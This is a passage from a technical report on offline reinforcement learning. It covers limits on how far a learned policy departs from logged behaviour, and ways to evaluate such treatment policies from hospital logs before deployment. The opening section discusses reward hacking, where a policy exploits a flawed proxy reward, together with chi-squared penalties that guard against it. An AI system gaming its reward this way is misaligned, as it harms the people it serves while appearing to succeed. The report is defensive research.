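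Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose two changes: limiting the chi-squared divergence instead of KL, and comparing the states and actions that the policies visit instead of their action probabilities in each state. Let d_π(s, a) be the discounted share of time that π spends taking action a in state s. Then

χ²(d_π‖d_μ) = E_{d_π}[d_π(s, a)/d_μ(s, a) − 1].

This average contains the ratio itself, whereas KL contains only its logarithm. For the one-in-a-million outcome above, the chi-squared divergence is about 100, compared with 0.08 for KL.

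Comparing visited states matters because small changes can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the original action probabilities, but the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost no limit on action probabilities alone can guarantee a minimum change in the true reward.

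Their own guarantee assumes that the flawed reward has a correlation of r > 0 with the true one over the original policy's states and actions, and that π visits no new ones. Measured in standard deviations under the original policy, the true reward then improves by at least

(1/r) × [improvement in the flawed reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

With r = 0.8, an improvement of 1 in the flawed reward guarantees a true improvement of at least 0.5 if χ² = 1. If χ² = 4, the bound is −0.25, which does not rule out a decrease in the true reward.

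The next table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five training runs in three of their simulations. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Limit | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| No limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
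| KL on visited states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared on visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |

All four penalties prevented the collapse. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, limiting the visited states helped more than switching from KL to chi-squared. For a language model that gives a single response, the two kinds of comparison are the same, and chi-squared scored 16.94 against 16.81 for KL, a small difference given the variation between runs. The results for each method use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a designer would not know.

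The method also depends on estimating the ratio d_π/d_μ. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that the method's policies still visited states and actions that the original policy never had, where the guarantee does not apply. They traced this to undertraining of the network that estimates the ratio, and training it longer greatly reduced such visits. They detected none in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but caution that the network may have missed rare cases.

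Laidlaw and colleagues trained their policies online in simulators, so they could observe which states each policy visited. A hospital with only a log would have to estimate those visits before it could limit them, and the estimates would be least reliable for treatments its doctors seldom tried.

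## Choosing the size of the budget

Every limit described so far has a number that somebody must choose, such as β for a KL penalty, N∧ for SPIBB or the budget B for BCOL. Liu and colleagues argue that B is easier to tune than the weight of a penalty because its meaning is clearer. A hospital can debate whether three departures per stay are too many, but would struggle to debate whether β should be 3. However, in the paper's experiments, the best budget varied greatly between tasks, and a bad choice could make the policy perform worse than simple imitation of the log.

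### Scores at three budgets

Liu and colleagues tested BCOL on 15 D4RL tasks. Nine are locomotion tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, which use three robots (Hopper, HalfCheetah and the two-legged Walker2d) with three logs each. The medium log comes from a partly trained policy, the medium-replay log contains the data gathered while that policy was learning, and the medium-expert log adds an expert's data to the medium data. In the other six tasks, called AntMaze, a four-legged robot must walk through a maze to a goal. A locomotion score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert, while a maze score is the percentage of episodes in which the robot reaches the goal.

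The experiments covered budgets of 1, 10 and 50, and settings of 0, 1, 10 and 100 for ω, the weight of the penalty that keeps the values for different budgets consistent. Each combination was trained with three random seeds. The table shows the summed scores for the SAC version.

| Tasks and ω | Behaviour cloning | B = 1 | B = 10 | B = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine locomotion tasks, ω = 1 | 467 | 675 | 677 | 576 |
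| Nine locomotion tasks, ω = 10 | 467 | 708 | 746 | 630 |
| Six mazes, ω = 0 | 100 | 69 | 113 | 396 |
| Six mazes, ω = 1 | 100 | 127 | 164 | 198 |

In the locomotion tasks, the SAC version did best with 10 departures and lost much of its gain with 50. The TD3 version was still improving at 50, with totals of 527, 628 and 686 at ω = 10. The best budget therefore depends on the learning algorithm as well as the task.

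The first departure appears to bring most of the gain, since cloning scores 467 in the locomotion tasks and BCOL with B = 1 scores 708. Liu and colleagues call this surprising and conclude that a few well-chosen actions on top of μ can be enough in these tasks. It would be remarkable if one action in an episode of up to 1,000 steps had so much effect. On Walker2d's medium-replay log, for example, the score rises from 26 to 79, but the TD3 version, which also makes at most one departure, scores only 26.

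Some of the 241 extra points may come from Liu and colleagues having a better cloned policy than the one in the paper that introduced IQL, rather than from the departure. The cloning scores are taken from that paper, and Liu and colleagues did not test B = 0, which would show how well their own clone performs by itself.

### Why the mazes need a larger budget

According to Liu and colleagues, the locomotion logs contain many near-optimal runs, which favours imitation. The maze logs contain few or none, so a policy has to join parts of different routes.

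Only reaching the goal counts, so a route with one missing connection scores the same as no route at all. In both large mazes, the SAC version scored 0 with budgets of 1 and 10. With a budget of 50, it scored 36 in one maze and 38 in the other. In the earlier four-state example, one departure from s1 likewise earns nothing, while two earn 10 points.

At B = 50, the policy made 20 departures on average in one small maze and 41 to 46 in the other five. Liu and colleagues take the unused departures as evidence that the policy plans when to depart instead of departing at every step until the budget runs out, but an episode that ends early can also leave departures unused. The averages of 41 to 46 suggest that the policy often used all 50 departures. Since Liu and colleagues tried no larger budget, the best budget for these mazes may be above 50.

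### When a small share of departures ruins the policy

The next table shows some of the worst results for the SAC version at B = 50.

| Log | Behaviour cloning | ω = 0 | ω = 1 | ω = 10 | ω = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 52.9 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 58.3 | 50.9 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 18.1 | 11.6 | 93.6 | 79.5 | 4.0 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 52.5 | 4.2 | 38.3 | 99.0 | 50.1 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 26.0 | 9.4 | 51.9 | 30.9 | 5.4 |

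Fifty departures are only 5% of a full 1,000-step episode, yet at ω = 0 Hopper's score on the medium log falls to 4.9, less than a tenth of cloning's score. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls over, so a few bad actions near the start can lose almost the entire return. If the robot falls within the first 50 steps, the policy may have departed at every step. The bound Bℓ from earlier in the report allows a loss this large because ℓ, the loss from one departure, can be as large as the return itself.

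The penalty that improves poor results on Hopper greatly lowers scores in the mazes. At B = 50, raising ω from 0 to 1 cuts the maze total from 396 to 198. At ω = 10, the score falls from 70 to 0 in one medium maze and from 36 and 38 to 0 in the large ones. The small mazes drop from about 90 each to 64 and 33. It is unclear why the same penalty has opposite effects in the two families.

Results are much less sensitive to ω when the budget is small. At B = 1, the locomotion total stays between 675 and 712 for all four values of ω. At B = 50, it is 630 at ω = 10, 576 at ω = 1, 333 at ω = 100, and below 333 without the penalty.

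Setting the budget too large also does more harm than setting it too small. If we use the best maze setting (B = 50, ω = 0) for locomotion, the policy does worse than cloning in at least seven of the nine tasks. If we use the best locomotion setting (B = 10, ω = 10) in the mazes, the total is 146, which misses most of the possible gain but is still above cloning's 100. Anyone who can't test a policy before using it therefore has good reason to start with a small budget.

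### Whether planning the departures matters

Liu and colleagues also removed parts of BCOL to find out which ones contribute to its scores.

- Without any budget, BCOL becomes ordinary offline SAC or TD3 with the same technical additions.
- Without any planning, an ordinary offline policy acts at B randomly chosen steps, and the cloned policy acts at the others.
- Without planning at run time, training is the same as in BCOL, but the policy again acts at B random steps.

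They found that the full method worked better overall than each of these, in both the SAC and TD3 versions. This suggests that neither a budget nor training that takes the budget into account is enough on its own.

These tests compare planned departures only with random ones. Liu and colleagues did not test a simpler rule, such as departing whenever the estimated gain exceeds a fixed threshold until the budget is gone. The random departures were also spread over the maximum length of an episode, so a robot that fell after 200 of 1,000 steps would have used only about a fifth of its budget. The random versions may therefore have made fewer departures than BCOL. The results show that timing matters, but not how much of the benefit requires dynamic programming.

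### How BCOL compares with other methods

Liu and colleagues report that the SAC version outperforms earlier methods on both the locomotion and maze totals, but their tables support this only for the mazes. A dash means they had no maze results for a method.

| Method | Locomotion | Mazes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 792 | – | – |
| ARMOR | 789 | – | – |
| RIQL | 759 | – | – |
| RAMBO | 753 | 67 | 820 |
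| BCOL (SAC) | 746 | 396 | 1,142 |
| One-step | 716 | 125 | 841 |
| CQL | 713 | 353 | 1,066 |
| CDC | 699 | 334 | 1,033 |
| IQL | 692 | 378 | 1,070 |
| BCOL (TD3) | 686 | 188 | 873 |
| TD3+BC | 669 | 171 | 840 |

Four methods score higher than BCOL on locomotion. Two of them, RAMBO and ARMOR, learn a model of the environment. (This ARMOR, from 2022, is unrelated to the language-model paper of the same name.) However, BCOL has the highest combined total among the methods with results for both families. On HalfCheetah's medium log, BCOL scores 50 and RAMBO 78, although Liu and colleagues write that BCOL never falls far behind the best method in any task.

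BCOL's lead over IQL in the mazes depends on a single task. In one of the small mazes, BCOL scores 90.0 and IQL scores 62.2. Without that maze, IQL would lead 316 to 306. With only three training runs per task, a difference of that size could easily be chance.

Most of the other scores come from earlier papers, whose implementations differ in many details. Liu and colleagues ran only CDC and TD3+BC themselves, so these are the fairest comparisons. CDC builds on SAC and penalises both the policy and its value estimates. BCOL beats CDC by 110 points in total, and the TD3 version of BCOL beats TD3+BC by 33. This is reasonable evidence that a budget can work better than a uniform penalty, provided B and ω are chosen well.

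### Choosing the budget by test score

Liu and colleagues chose B and ω by overall test score, with separate settings for locomotion and mazes. They note that the competing methods were also tuned this way, or even separately for each task. The comparison may therefore be fair, but the scores overstate what BCOL would achieve for a user who has only a log. If all 15 tasks must share one setting, the best of the twelve combinations is B = 10 with ω = 10, which totals 892, 250 points below the reported 1,142.

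Each reported score averages 300 test episodes. If each of the twelve combinations was also tested on 300 episodes, choosing among them took 3,600 episodes per task. In a hospital, each episode would be a patient's stay, and many of those patients would be treated under policies that turned out worse than the doctors.

Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that published results are often not comparable because each paper does a different, usually unstated, amount of online tuning. They propose treating tuning as part of the method and counting the online episodes it uses. For each algorithm, they train 20 policies with settings drawn from a fixed range. They then repeatedly take eight of these policies and run a selection algorithm that tries one policy per episode. They plot the chosen policy's true average score against the number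 of trial episodes.

They applied this test to ten algorithms on nine datasets, and none did well consistently. ReBRAC, a refinement of TD3+BC, was best for at least one number of trials on five datasets, and IQL was on four. The three model-based methods never beat behaviour cloning outside locomotion, a pattern similar to RAMBO's in the table above. Neither this comparison nor the one by Liu and colleagues included both BCOL and ReBRAC.

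Trying more policies did not always lead to a better choice. On Hopper's medium log, some ReBRAC policies had a lower average score than others but a higher maximum score. Such a policy can look best when each is tried only once, and the chance of picking one rose at first as the selection algorithm tried more policies. A hospital that tried each budget on a few patients could make the same mistake. Fellows, Wibault and Berdica, in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose tuning from the log alone, which avoids such trials but depends on how well a new policy's return can be predicted from the log.

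No one appears to have independently replicated BCOL's results, and researchers have since moved to harder benchmarks. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) introduced 85 datasets whose longest task takes about 3,000 steps, compared with about 400 for D4RL's AntMaze. The benchmark is designed for policies that can reach many different goals, but it also has single-task versions for ordinary offline learning. All the experiments in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) use those versions.

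BCOL does not appear to have been tested on OGBench, where its budgets might have to be much larger. A budget of 50 departures on a 400-step route allows one for every eight steps, and the same rate over 3,000 steps would be 375 departures. Training with larger budgets would also require more computation.

### Evidence from language models

BCOL assumes that a few decisions matter much more than the rest. Some of the most direct evidence for this comes from language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with SimpleRL and DAPO, two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning on math problems. SimpleRL gave almost the same token probabilities as the base model at more than 98% of positions, and DAPO did so at more than 83%.

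The team then had the base model write the answers, but the trained model supplied the next token wherever the two models' probabilities differed by more than a threshold. After a maximum number of these interventions, the base model continued alone. The table shows how many tokens had to change before the base model roughly matched the trained one on AIME, a mathematics competition.

| Trained version and test | Base model's accuracy | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy with changes | Trained model's accuracy |
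|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 8.2% | 38 (3.9%) | over 25% | 25.5% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 5.3% | 13 (1.5%) | over 14% | 12.7% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 8.2% | 280 (7.8%) | over 44% | 44.8% |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 5% | 230 (6.5%) | over 33% | 32% |

Accuracy rose steadily with the number of interventions, without the sudden jump seen in the large mazes. In the reverse experiment, the SimpleRL version wrote the answers, and substituting an average of 29 tokens from the base model reduced its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 25.5% to below 8.3%. Most of the substituted tokens were plausible continuations. A small number of departures can therefore reduce accuracy as easily as raise it, even when each one looks harmless.

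This supports BCOL's premise but provides little evidence about whether BCOL can find the important decisions. The models learned through online reinforcement learning, training on their own answers with a reward for each correct one, so their choices had been tried and scored. The experiment also used the fully trained model to locate the important tokens.

How many decisions need to change also depends on the training method. *Rebellious Student* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO, a widely used online method, with a variant called RLRT. In correct answers, RLRT gives extra weight to tokens that the model would have been less likely to choose if it had seen a solution first. RLRT changed the base model's probabilities at far more positions than GRPO did, and one 8-billion-parameter model scored 27.9% on AIME 2024 when trained with RLRT, compared with 19.8% with GRPO. A tight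 limit on the number of changes could have prevented that improvement.

### A procedure for raising the budget

A cautious user can start with no departures and allow more only when the evidence supports them:

1. Set a ceiling before looking at any results. If one departure could cost 2 points and the hospital will accept an average loss of 4, B cannot exceed 2. For an untried dose, the loss from one departure has to come from medical knowledge or a worst-case assumption.
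2. Evaluate B = 0. This shows how much performance is lost by replacing the doctors with the cloned policy. Without this figure, a later gain could be due to the clone, as in BCOL's locomotion results.
3. Raise B one step at a time, and estimate the return and its margin of error at each budget.
4. Stop when another departure adds little to the estimated return, or when it adds less than it takes away through greater uncertainty.

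In an invented example, suppose the hospital's ceiling is 3 and its estimates are as follows.

| B | Estimated return | Margin of error | Lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.2 | 11.8 |
| 1 | 12.8 | 0.4 | 12.4 |
| 2 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 12.8 |
| 3 | 13.8 | 1.3 | 12.5 |

The estimated return is highest at B = 3, but the lower end of its range is highest at B = 2, so the hospital would allow two departures. The range widens as B increases because fewer logged stays resemble what the policy would do.

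BCOL's Q values can't replace the estimates in the second column. Training pushes them not to fall as the budget grows, so they will tend to be highest at the largest budget, even where the policy's true score collapses, as it did on Hopper.

Training is less of an obstacle, since one run learns values and policies for every budget up to its maximum. In principle, the hospital could train once and start the policy with different budgets. But the budgets share most of one network, so instability at B = 50 could also worsen the policy for B = 2. Separate runs are safer if the hospital has enough compute for them.

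Stopping at the first flat stretch can miss a better budget when several departures are useful only in combination. In the large mazes, this procedure would have stopped long before B = 50, because the first ten departures brought no improvement. If doctors know that a treatment requires three coordinated changes, the hospital can compare B = 0 directly with B = 3, provided its ceiling allows three departures.

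## Evaluating the policy from logged data before deployment

Raising the budget B step by step requires an estimated return and a margin of error for each value. A hospital has to calculate both from stays in which the doctors made all the decisions, a task called off-policy evaluation. It can reweight the logged stays to resemble those the new policy would produce, or it can learn the new policy's Q function from the log. A small budget makes reweighting much more accurate. Neither approach can correct for clinical signs the doctors acted on but did not record.

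### Importance sampling

The importance weight of a logged episode is the product of its importance ratios:

w = π(a₀|s₀)/μ(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁)/μ(a₁|s₁) × …

Importance sampling estimates the return of π as the average of w times the logged return. An episode that π would produce three times as often as μ therefore counts three times. The estimate is correct on average, because an episode's probability under μ multiplied by w is its probability under π.

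This requires the true action probabilities of the logging policy μ, and the new policy π must not take any action that μ never takes. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) proves that if π does take such actions and returns cannot be negative, the estimate is too low on average. Liu and colleagues point out in their 2019 paper on policy gradients that if μ always chooses the same action in each state, the log cannot be used to evaluate any other policy without further assumptions.

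When π always gives one particular dose, a stay has zero weight unless the doctor gave that dose too. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) therefore describes the method as selecting the logged patients whose treatment matched the new policy's recommendations.

Ordinary importance sampling is noisy because the number of matching stays varies by chance. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes, so its estimate always lies between the lowest and highest logged return. This estimate is slightly biased in small samples, but usually varies much less than the ordinary one.

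The effective sample size indicates how much data is left after weighting:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

If 1,000 of 10,000 stays have a weight of 10 and the rest have a weight of 0, n_eff is 10,000² / (1,000 × 10²) = 1,000.

A large effective sample size does not make an estimate trustworthy. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) warns that a sepsis policy which never treats critically ill patients can get a very high estimate, because doctors rarely withhold treatment from such patients. Suppose a log has 500 mild and 500 critical cases, and each patient had a 1 in 2 chance of being left untreated if mild, but only 1 in 1,000 if critical. There is a 61% chance that the log contains no untreated critical patients. In that case, the weighted estimate for a policy of treating nobody comes entirely from about 250 mild patients, most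 of whom recovered. The effective sample size of about 250 looks adequate, but the average weight is only about 0.5 when it should be close to 1.

### Why a limit on departures helps

BCOL's remaining budget depends only on the starting budget, the policies and the states so far, so an analyst can recompute it by replaying each logged stay. The importance ratio is 1 at steps where Select follows the doctors and π(a|s, b)/μ(a|s), for the logged dose a, at steps where it departs from them. At most B ratios in a stay can differ from 1.

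Suppose the log has 10,000 stays, μ would have given each of the policy's new doses with probability 0.1, and returns under the new policy average 13 points with a standard deviation of 4. The table shows the standard error of each estimate, which is its typical error due to chance.

| Departures per stay | Matching stays | Weight of each | Standard error, ordinary | Standard error, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
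| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 10 | 1,000 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 10,000 | 13.6 | 4 |

Each further departure reduces the number of matching stays by a factor of ten. With four departures, there is a 37% chance that the log contains no matching stay, which would leave the weighted estimate undefined. If the policy gave such a dose at all 20 decisions, only one stay in 10^20 would match.

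More generally, if no departure multiplies an action's probability by more than c, the effective sample size is at least about n/c^B. The same factor, c^B, limits how much more likely the policy can make a rare event.

Small changes at every step can reduce the effective sample size more than a few large ones, but only in long episodes. Suppose μ chooses between two actions with equal probability and π shifts this to 55% and 45% in every state. The average of w² then grows by 1% per step. The effective sample size is about the number of episodes divided by that average, so for 10,000 episodes it is about 8,200 if each has 20 decisions, but less than one if each has 1,000.

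The TD3 version of BCOL loses the benefit of a small budget here, because the doses it chooses will almost never exactly match the logged ones. A hospital could group doses into a few levels, as clinical studies often do, and train a policy to choose among them.

Estimating how often each policy visits each state avoids multiplying ratios along the whole episode. According to the 2019 paper by Liu and colleagues, this often greatly reduces the variance, but in the worst case the variance can be just as high.

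### When μ is an estimate

Hospitals have to estimate the doctors' probabilities, and *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), a survey, stresses that off-policy evaluation depends critically on the precision of that estimate. Suppose an episode has 1,000 decisions and each ratio is 1% too high. Their product is then too high by a factor of 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. If each ratio were instead equally likely to be 1% too high or too low, independently of the others, the errors would mostly cancel, and the product would typically be off by a factor of about 1.4.

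Weighted importance sampling removes an error that multiplies every weight by the same factor, but it does not help if the error affects only some patients. If μ̂ is inaccurate only for the sickest patients, their stays could be weighted 21,000 times too heavily relative to everyone else's.

With a budget of ten, an analyst can set the other 990 ratios to exactly 1 and estimate only ten. If each estimate is 1% too high, the product is about 10% too high. However, setting a ratio to 1 assumes that whoever produced the log will still decide at that step after deployment, and in the same way. This is reasonable if the doctors keep making those decisions and do not change their habits because of the new system. If the clone μ̂ takes over, the correct ratio is μ̂(a|s)/μ(a|s), and using 1 leaves all the losses from imitation out of the estimate.

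### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation estimates the value of a finished policy with repeated backups. It resembles SARSA, except that it uses the new policy's next action instead of the doctor's. For BCOL's policy, the update is

Q(s, b, a) ← r + γ × (the average of Q(s′, b − 1, ·) over π(·|s′, b)) if Select departs in s′,

Q(s, b, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, b, a′) if it follows the doctors, where a′ is the logged dose.

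The policy and Select stay fixed throughout, so no maximum pushes the estimates upwards. At most B steps along any chain of backups use a dose the doctor may not have given. The method needs no estimate of μ for the remaining steps, as long as the doctors make the decisions at those steps.

Fitted Q evaluation assumes that the recorded state includes everything relevant to what happens next and that the network can represent the policy's true Q function. The log must also cover the new doses, or the network must extrapolate correctly to them. When a dose is missing from the log, importance sampling has no matching stays to use, but fitted Q evaluation still returns an estimate. The analyst should run it on stays that were not used for training, because reusing the training data could reproduce the errors that led the policy to choose a dose.

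Fitted Q evaluation is still far better than reading off the Q values from training. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026), a study of treatment after a stroke, reports training values 5 to 131 times as large as the fitted estimates across about 450 runs. It also cites a 2021 study by Tang and Wiens on ranking policies without online tests, in which fitted Q evaluation had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the policies' true order, while training values stayed below 0.3. This is encouraging for a hospital comparing departure budgets, which mainly needs the order to be right, but the top-ranked policy can still be harmful if all the candidates are.

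Doubly robust estimates combine the two methods. For each stay, they calculate

V̂(s₀) + Σ_t γ^t w_t [r_t + γV̂(s_{t+1}) − Q̂(s_t, a_t)],

where w_t is the product of the ratios up to step t. The brackets measure how far the fitted values miss what happened. If either the Q function or the weights are correct, the estimate is correct on average. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that its accuracy still depends on the effective sample size.

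Sharma and colleagues evaluated their blood-pressure policy with a doubly robust estimate on 1,000 stays held out of training. The policy left more than 95% of decisions to the doctors. The stays averaged 58 decisions, so it departed from the doctors' choices fewer than about three times per stay on average. They had to estimate both μ and the Q function, and expected each estimate to be inaccurate for some kinds of patient.

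In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) had a language model imitate clinicians and propose several treatments, then used a separate value estimate to choose one. Their doubly robust estimate of the policy's value was 0.214 higher than the clinicians', with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. Fitted Q evaluation gave a consistent result, but this is weaker confirmation than an independent method would provide, because a doubly robust estimate already contains a fitted Q function. They also had to cap fewer large importance ratios when choosing among clinician-like proposals than when choosing the highest-valued treatment overall. Capping reduces variance but biases the estimate, so staying close to the clinicians' behaviour made the policy easier to evaluate.

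### The high-confidence test

An estimate above the doctors' average may be due to luck. The test in Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, limits the chance of deploying a worse policy for this reason. The user sets a minimum return, such as the doctors' average, and an acceptable error probability δ. The test then has four steps:

1. Put a fifth of the logged episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
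2. Use only the training set to find one candidate policy.
3. Calculate a lower bound on the candidate's return from the test set, such that the bound is too high with probability at most δ.
4. Deploy the candidate if the bound reaches the minimum. Otherwise, report that no solution was found and keep the existing policy.

The lower bound is difficult to calculate because a few episodes can have very large weights. In a simulated task with 20 decisions, where a car must get up a hill, the largest possible weighted return was about 2.5 billion, although unweighted returns lay between 0 and 1. The largest weighted return in 100,000 episodes was 316, and the average was 0.191. Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on the range of possible values, gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000.

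Thomas and colleagues solved this by replacing every weighted return above a cutoff C with C. This can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the new average is also valid for the original one. For m test episodes, the bound is

Ȳ − √(2v ln(2/δ)/m) − 7C ln(2/δ)/(3(m − 1)),

where Ȳ and v are the mean and variance of the cut-off returns. A small part of the data, set aside in advance, determines C. In the car task, the best cutoff was around 100, and the bound was 0.154.

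A count budget reduces the weights directly. In the hospital example, suppose the doctors average 12 points, the new policy would average 13, and returns range from 0 to 20. Of 10,000 stays, 8,000 are available for the test. The next table applies the formula to ordinary importance sampling at δ = 0.05, with C set to the largest possible weighted return.

| Departures per stay | Lower bound | Stays needed to guarantee 12 points |
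|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 210,000 |
| 3 | below 0 | 2.1 million |

Even the policy with one departure fails the test, although it is one point better than the doctors. A bound based on Student's t-test would be about 12.2, so the policy would pass. The t-test assumes that the average weighted return is normally distributed, which is plausible with 800 matching stays but not with eight. Much of the margin comes from chance variation in the number of matches, so a doubly robust estimate could also narrow it.

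Real applications can require a lot of data. In a simulator built from an online advertiser's records, the existing policy produced 0.0765 clicks per 20 decisions and the new one produced 0.086, but the test needed 2 million episodes to confirm an improvement. In the car task, the strictest version needed 900 episodes, but Thomas and colleagues reduced this to 400 by allowing only mixtures of the new policy and the old one. When they ran the test repeatedly on growing logs, it wrongly accepted a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases, although δ allowed 5%.

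The guarantee assumes that μ is known and that future patients resemble past ones, and it covers only the average return.

### Choosing between budgets

If a hospital tests budgets of 1, 2 and 3 on the same test set, each test could wrongly approve a policy. With k tests at level δ, the chance of at least one wrong approval can be as high as kδ, so three tests at 5% carry a risk of up to 15%. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) gives this limit as a correction to the original paper, which had stated 2δ for any number of repetitions.

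The simplest correction is to run each test at δ/k, or 1.7% for three budgets. In the example, this lowers the t-test bound for one departure from 12.2 to just over 12.0, so the policy barely passes. Alternatively, the hospital can use the training set to choose the most promising budget and test only that one, as the original method does.

A hospital that wants to raise its budget gradually can instead test budgets one at a time, in an order it must fix in advance. It tests B = 1 at the full 5%, goes on to B = 2 only if B = 1 passes, and stops at the first failure. It can approve an unsafe budget only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes. This happens at most 5% of the time, so the hospital doesn't need to correct for running several tests.

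Passing the safety test means only that the policy trained under a budget is probably no worse than the doctors. Among the budgets that pass, the hospital can choose the one with the highest estimated return on the training set. The hospital could instead choose the one with the highest test result without invalidating the safety test, but the estimated return of the chosen policy would tend to be too high.

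### Decisions that depended on something unrecorded

Suppose doctors look at each patient before choosing a dose but don't record what they see. Among the patients who share one recorded state, half look well and half look grey.

| | Patients who look well | Patients who look grey |
|---|---|---|
| Share who received a high dose | 20% | 0% |
| Average return after a high dose | 18 | 4 |
| Average return after another dose | 14 | 10 |

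In the log, the 10% of patients who received a high dose averaged 18 points, and patients in this state averaged 12.4 overall. Importance sampling and fitted Q evaluation both estimate a return of 18 for a policy with B = 1 that always gives a high dose here. Its true return is 11, because half of its patients look grey. The policy appears to be 5.6 points better than the logged average but is actually 1.4 points worse.

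This problem is called hidden confounding. More data would only make the wrong estimate more precise, and with enough stays the policy would easily pass the high-confidence test. A budget limits the number of decisions that this error can affect, if doctors make the others. It does not reduce the error at each departure, and BCOL tends to depart where estimated gains are largest, which may be where the bias is greatest.

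Even at B = 0, replacing the doctors with a clone that perfectly reproduces the logged probabilities lowers the average from 12.4 points to 11.9. The clone gives a high dose to 10% of patients regardless of how they look. An evaluation that sets its ratios to 1 would not detect the difference.

*Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) illustrates the same problem with a windy corridor beside lava. An expert who can feel the wind walks forward only when it is safe. Forward steps in the log therefore almost always succeed, and a policy that cannot observe the wind learns to overvalue them.

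In general, an analyst cannot recover the true value from such a log, because different hidden facts could have produced the same records, but can calculate a worst case. In the hospital example, a high dose averaged 18 points in the 10% of patients who received it, and could have led to anything from 0 to 20 points in the rest. The true value of giving everyone the high dose is therefore between 1.8 and 19.8 points. The lower figure assumes the lowest possible return for everyone who received another dose, so it can never exceed the doctors' average, and without further assumptions the worst case cannot justify a departure from the doctors' behaviour.

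Researchers therefore add assumptions to narrow the range. Huang and colleagues note that a 2025 paper by Zhang and Bareinboim applied worst-case bounds to off-policy evaluation. For continuous actions, Huang and colleagues assume that similar actions have similar results, and that cases in which the expert chose similar actions are similar. Their method trains on pessimistic predictions of the results of unchosen actions. In simulations, it reached the goal more often than standard training did. The method also assumes that the hidden factor is drawn afresh at every step. This assumption may suit gusts of wind, but a patient who looks grey now will probably still look grey in four hours.

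### A case from stroke care

Logged data can also mislead an evaluation. Rhee trained policies on the records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. Although each patient had only two decisions, one in the acute phase and one at discharge, with six drug strategies to choose from, the effective sample size was 0.21% of the total, or about 94 patients. Two departures to treatments that doctors chose 4.6% of the time would shrink the sample by the same amount, because 4.6% of 4.6% is about 0.21%. Limiting the number of departures is therefore not enough if the new actions are rare in the logs.

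Rhee relied on fitted Q evaluation instead. The reward was based on disability after three months, with a penalty for early deterioration. The policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), and a standard check suggested that only a very strong hidden cause could explain away the result. But sicker patients received more intensive treatment and had worse outcomes, and the reward largely reflected how ill patients had been on arrival.

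To test for this, Rhee predicted each patient's outcome from information recorded before treatment and subtracted the prediction from the reward. After the same correction to the deterioration penalty, the gain fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291). Rhee estimates that the correction could remove up to about 27% of a real treatment effect, too little to explain a 75% drop. However, the corrected reward also left out an extra penalty for death and a bonus for good recovery, so the correction was not the only difference between the two results.

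A second comparison, based on disability after one year, avoids most of this difficulty. Subtracting a prediction made before treatment from each patient's reward reduced the estimated gain from 0.0133 to −0.0004. The amount subtracted is the same whichever drugs the patient receives, so it can't change which treatment is best or how much better it is than the doctors' choice. An accurate evaluation would have found the same gain both times, so the original gain was probably an estimation error.

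## Running the policy and adding explicit safety constraints

A policy that passes its tests on logged data can still fail on the ward, where its departures from logged behaviour change the states it encounters. BCOL's budget caps the number of departures, but the hospital also has to check whether they help and to limit harm unrelated to them.

### What to record at each departure

Liu and colleagues do not describe how to monitor BCOL in use, but the Select rule already calculates much of what a hospital needs for this. At each departure, the system should store the patient's state, the remaining budget b, the dose, its probability under π, and the predicted gain (the difference between the two averages that Select compares).

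Nobody can observe the actual gain for one patient, but the hospital can compare the average return Q predicted with the average return patients had. If Q predicted an average of 15 points for doses that departed from the doctors' and the actual average was 12, Q overestimated the return from those doses by 3 points on average. This comparison doesn't show whether the doctors' doses would have done better.

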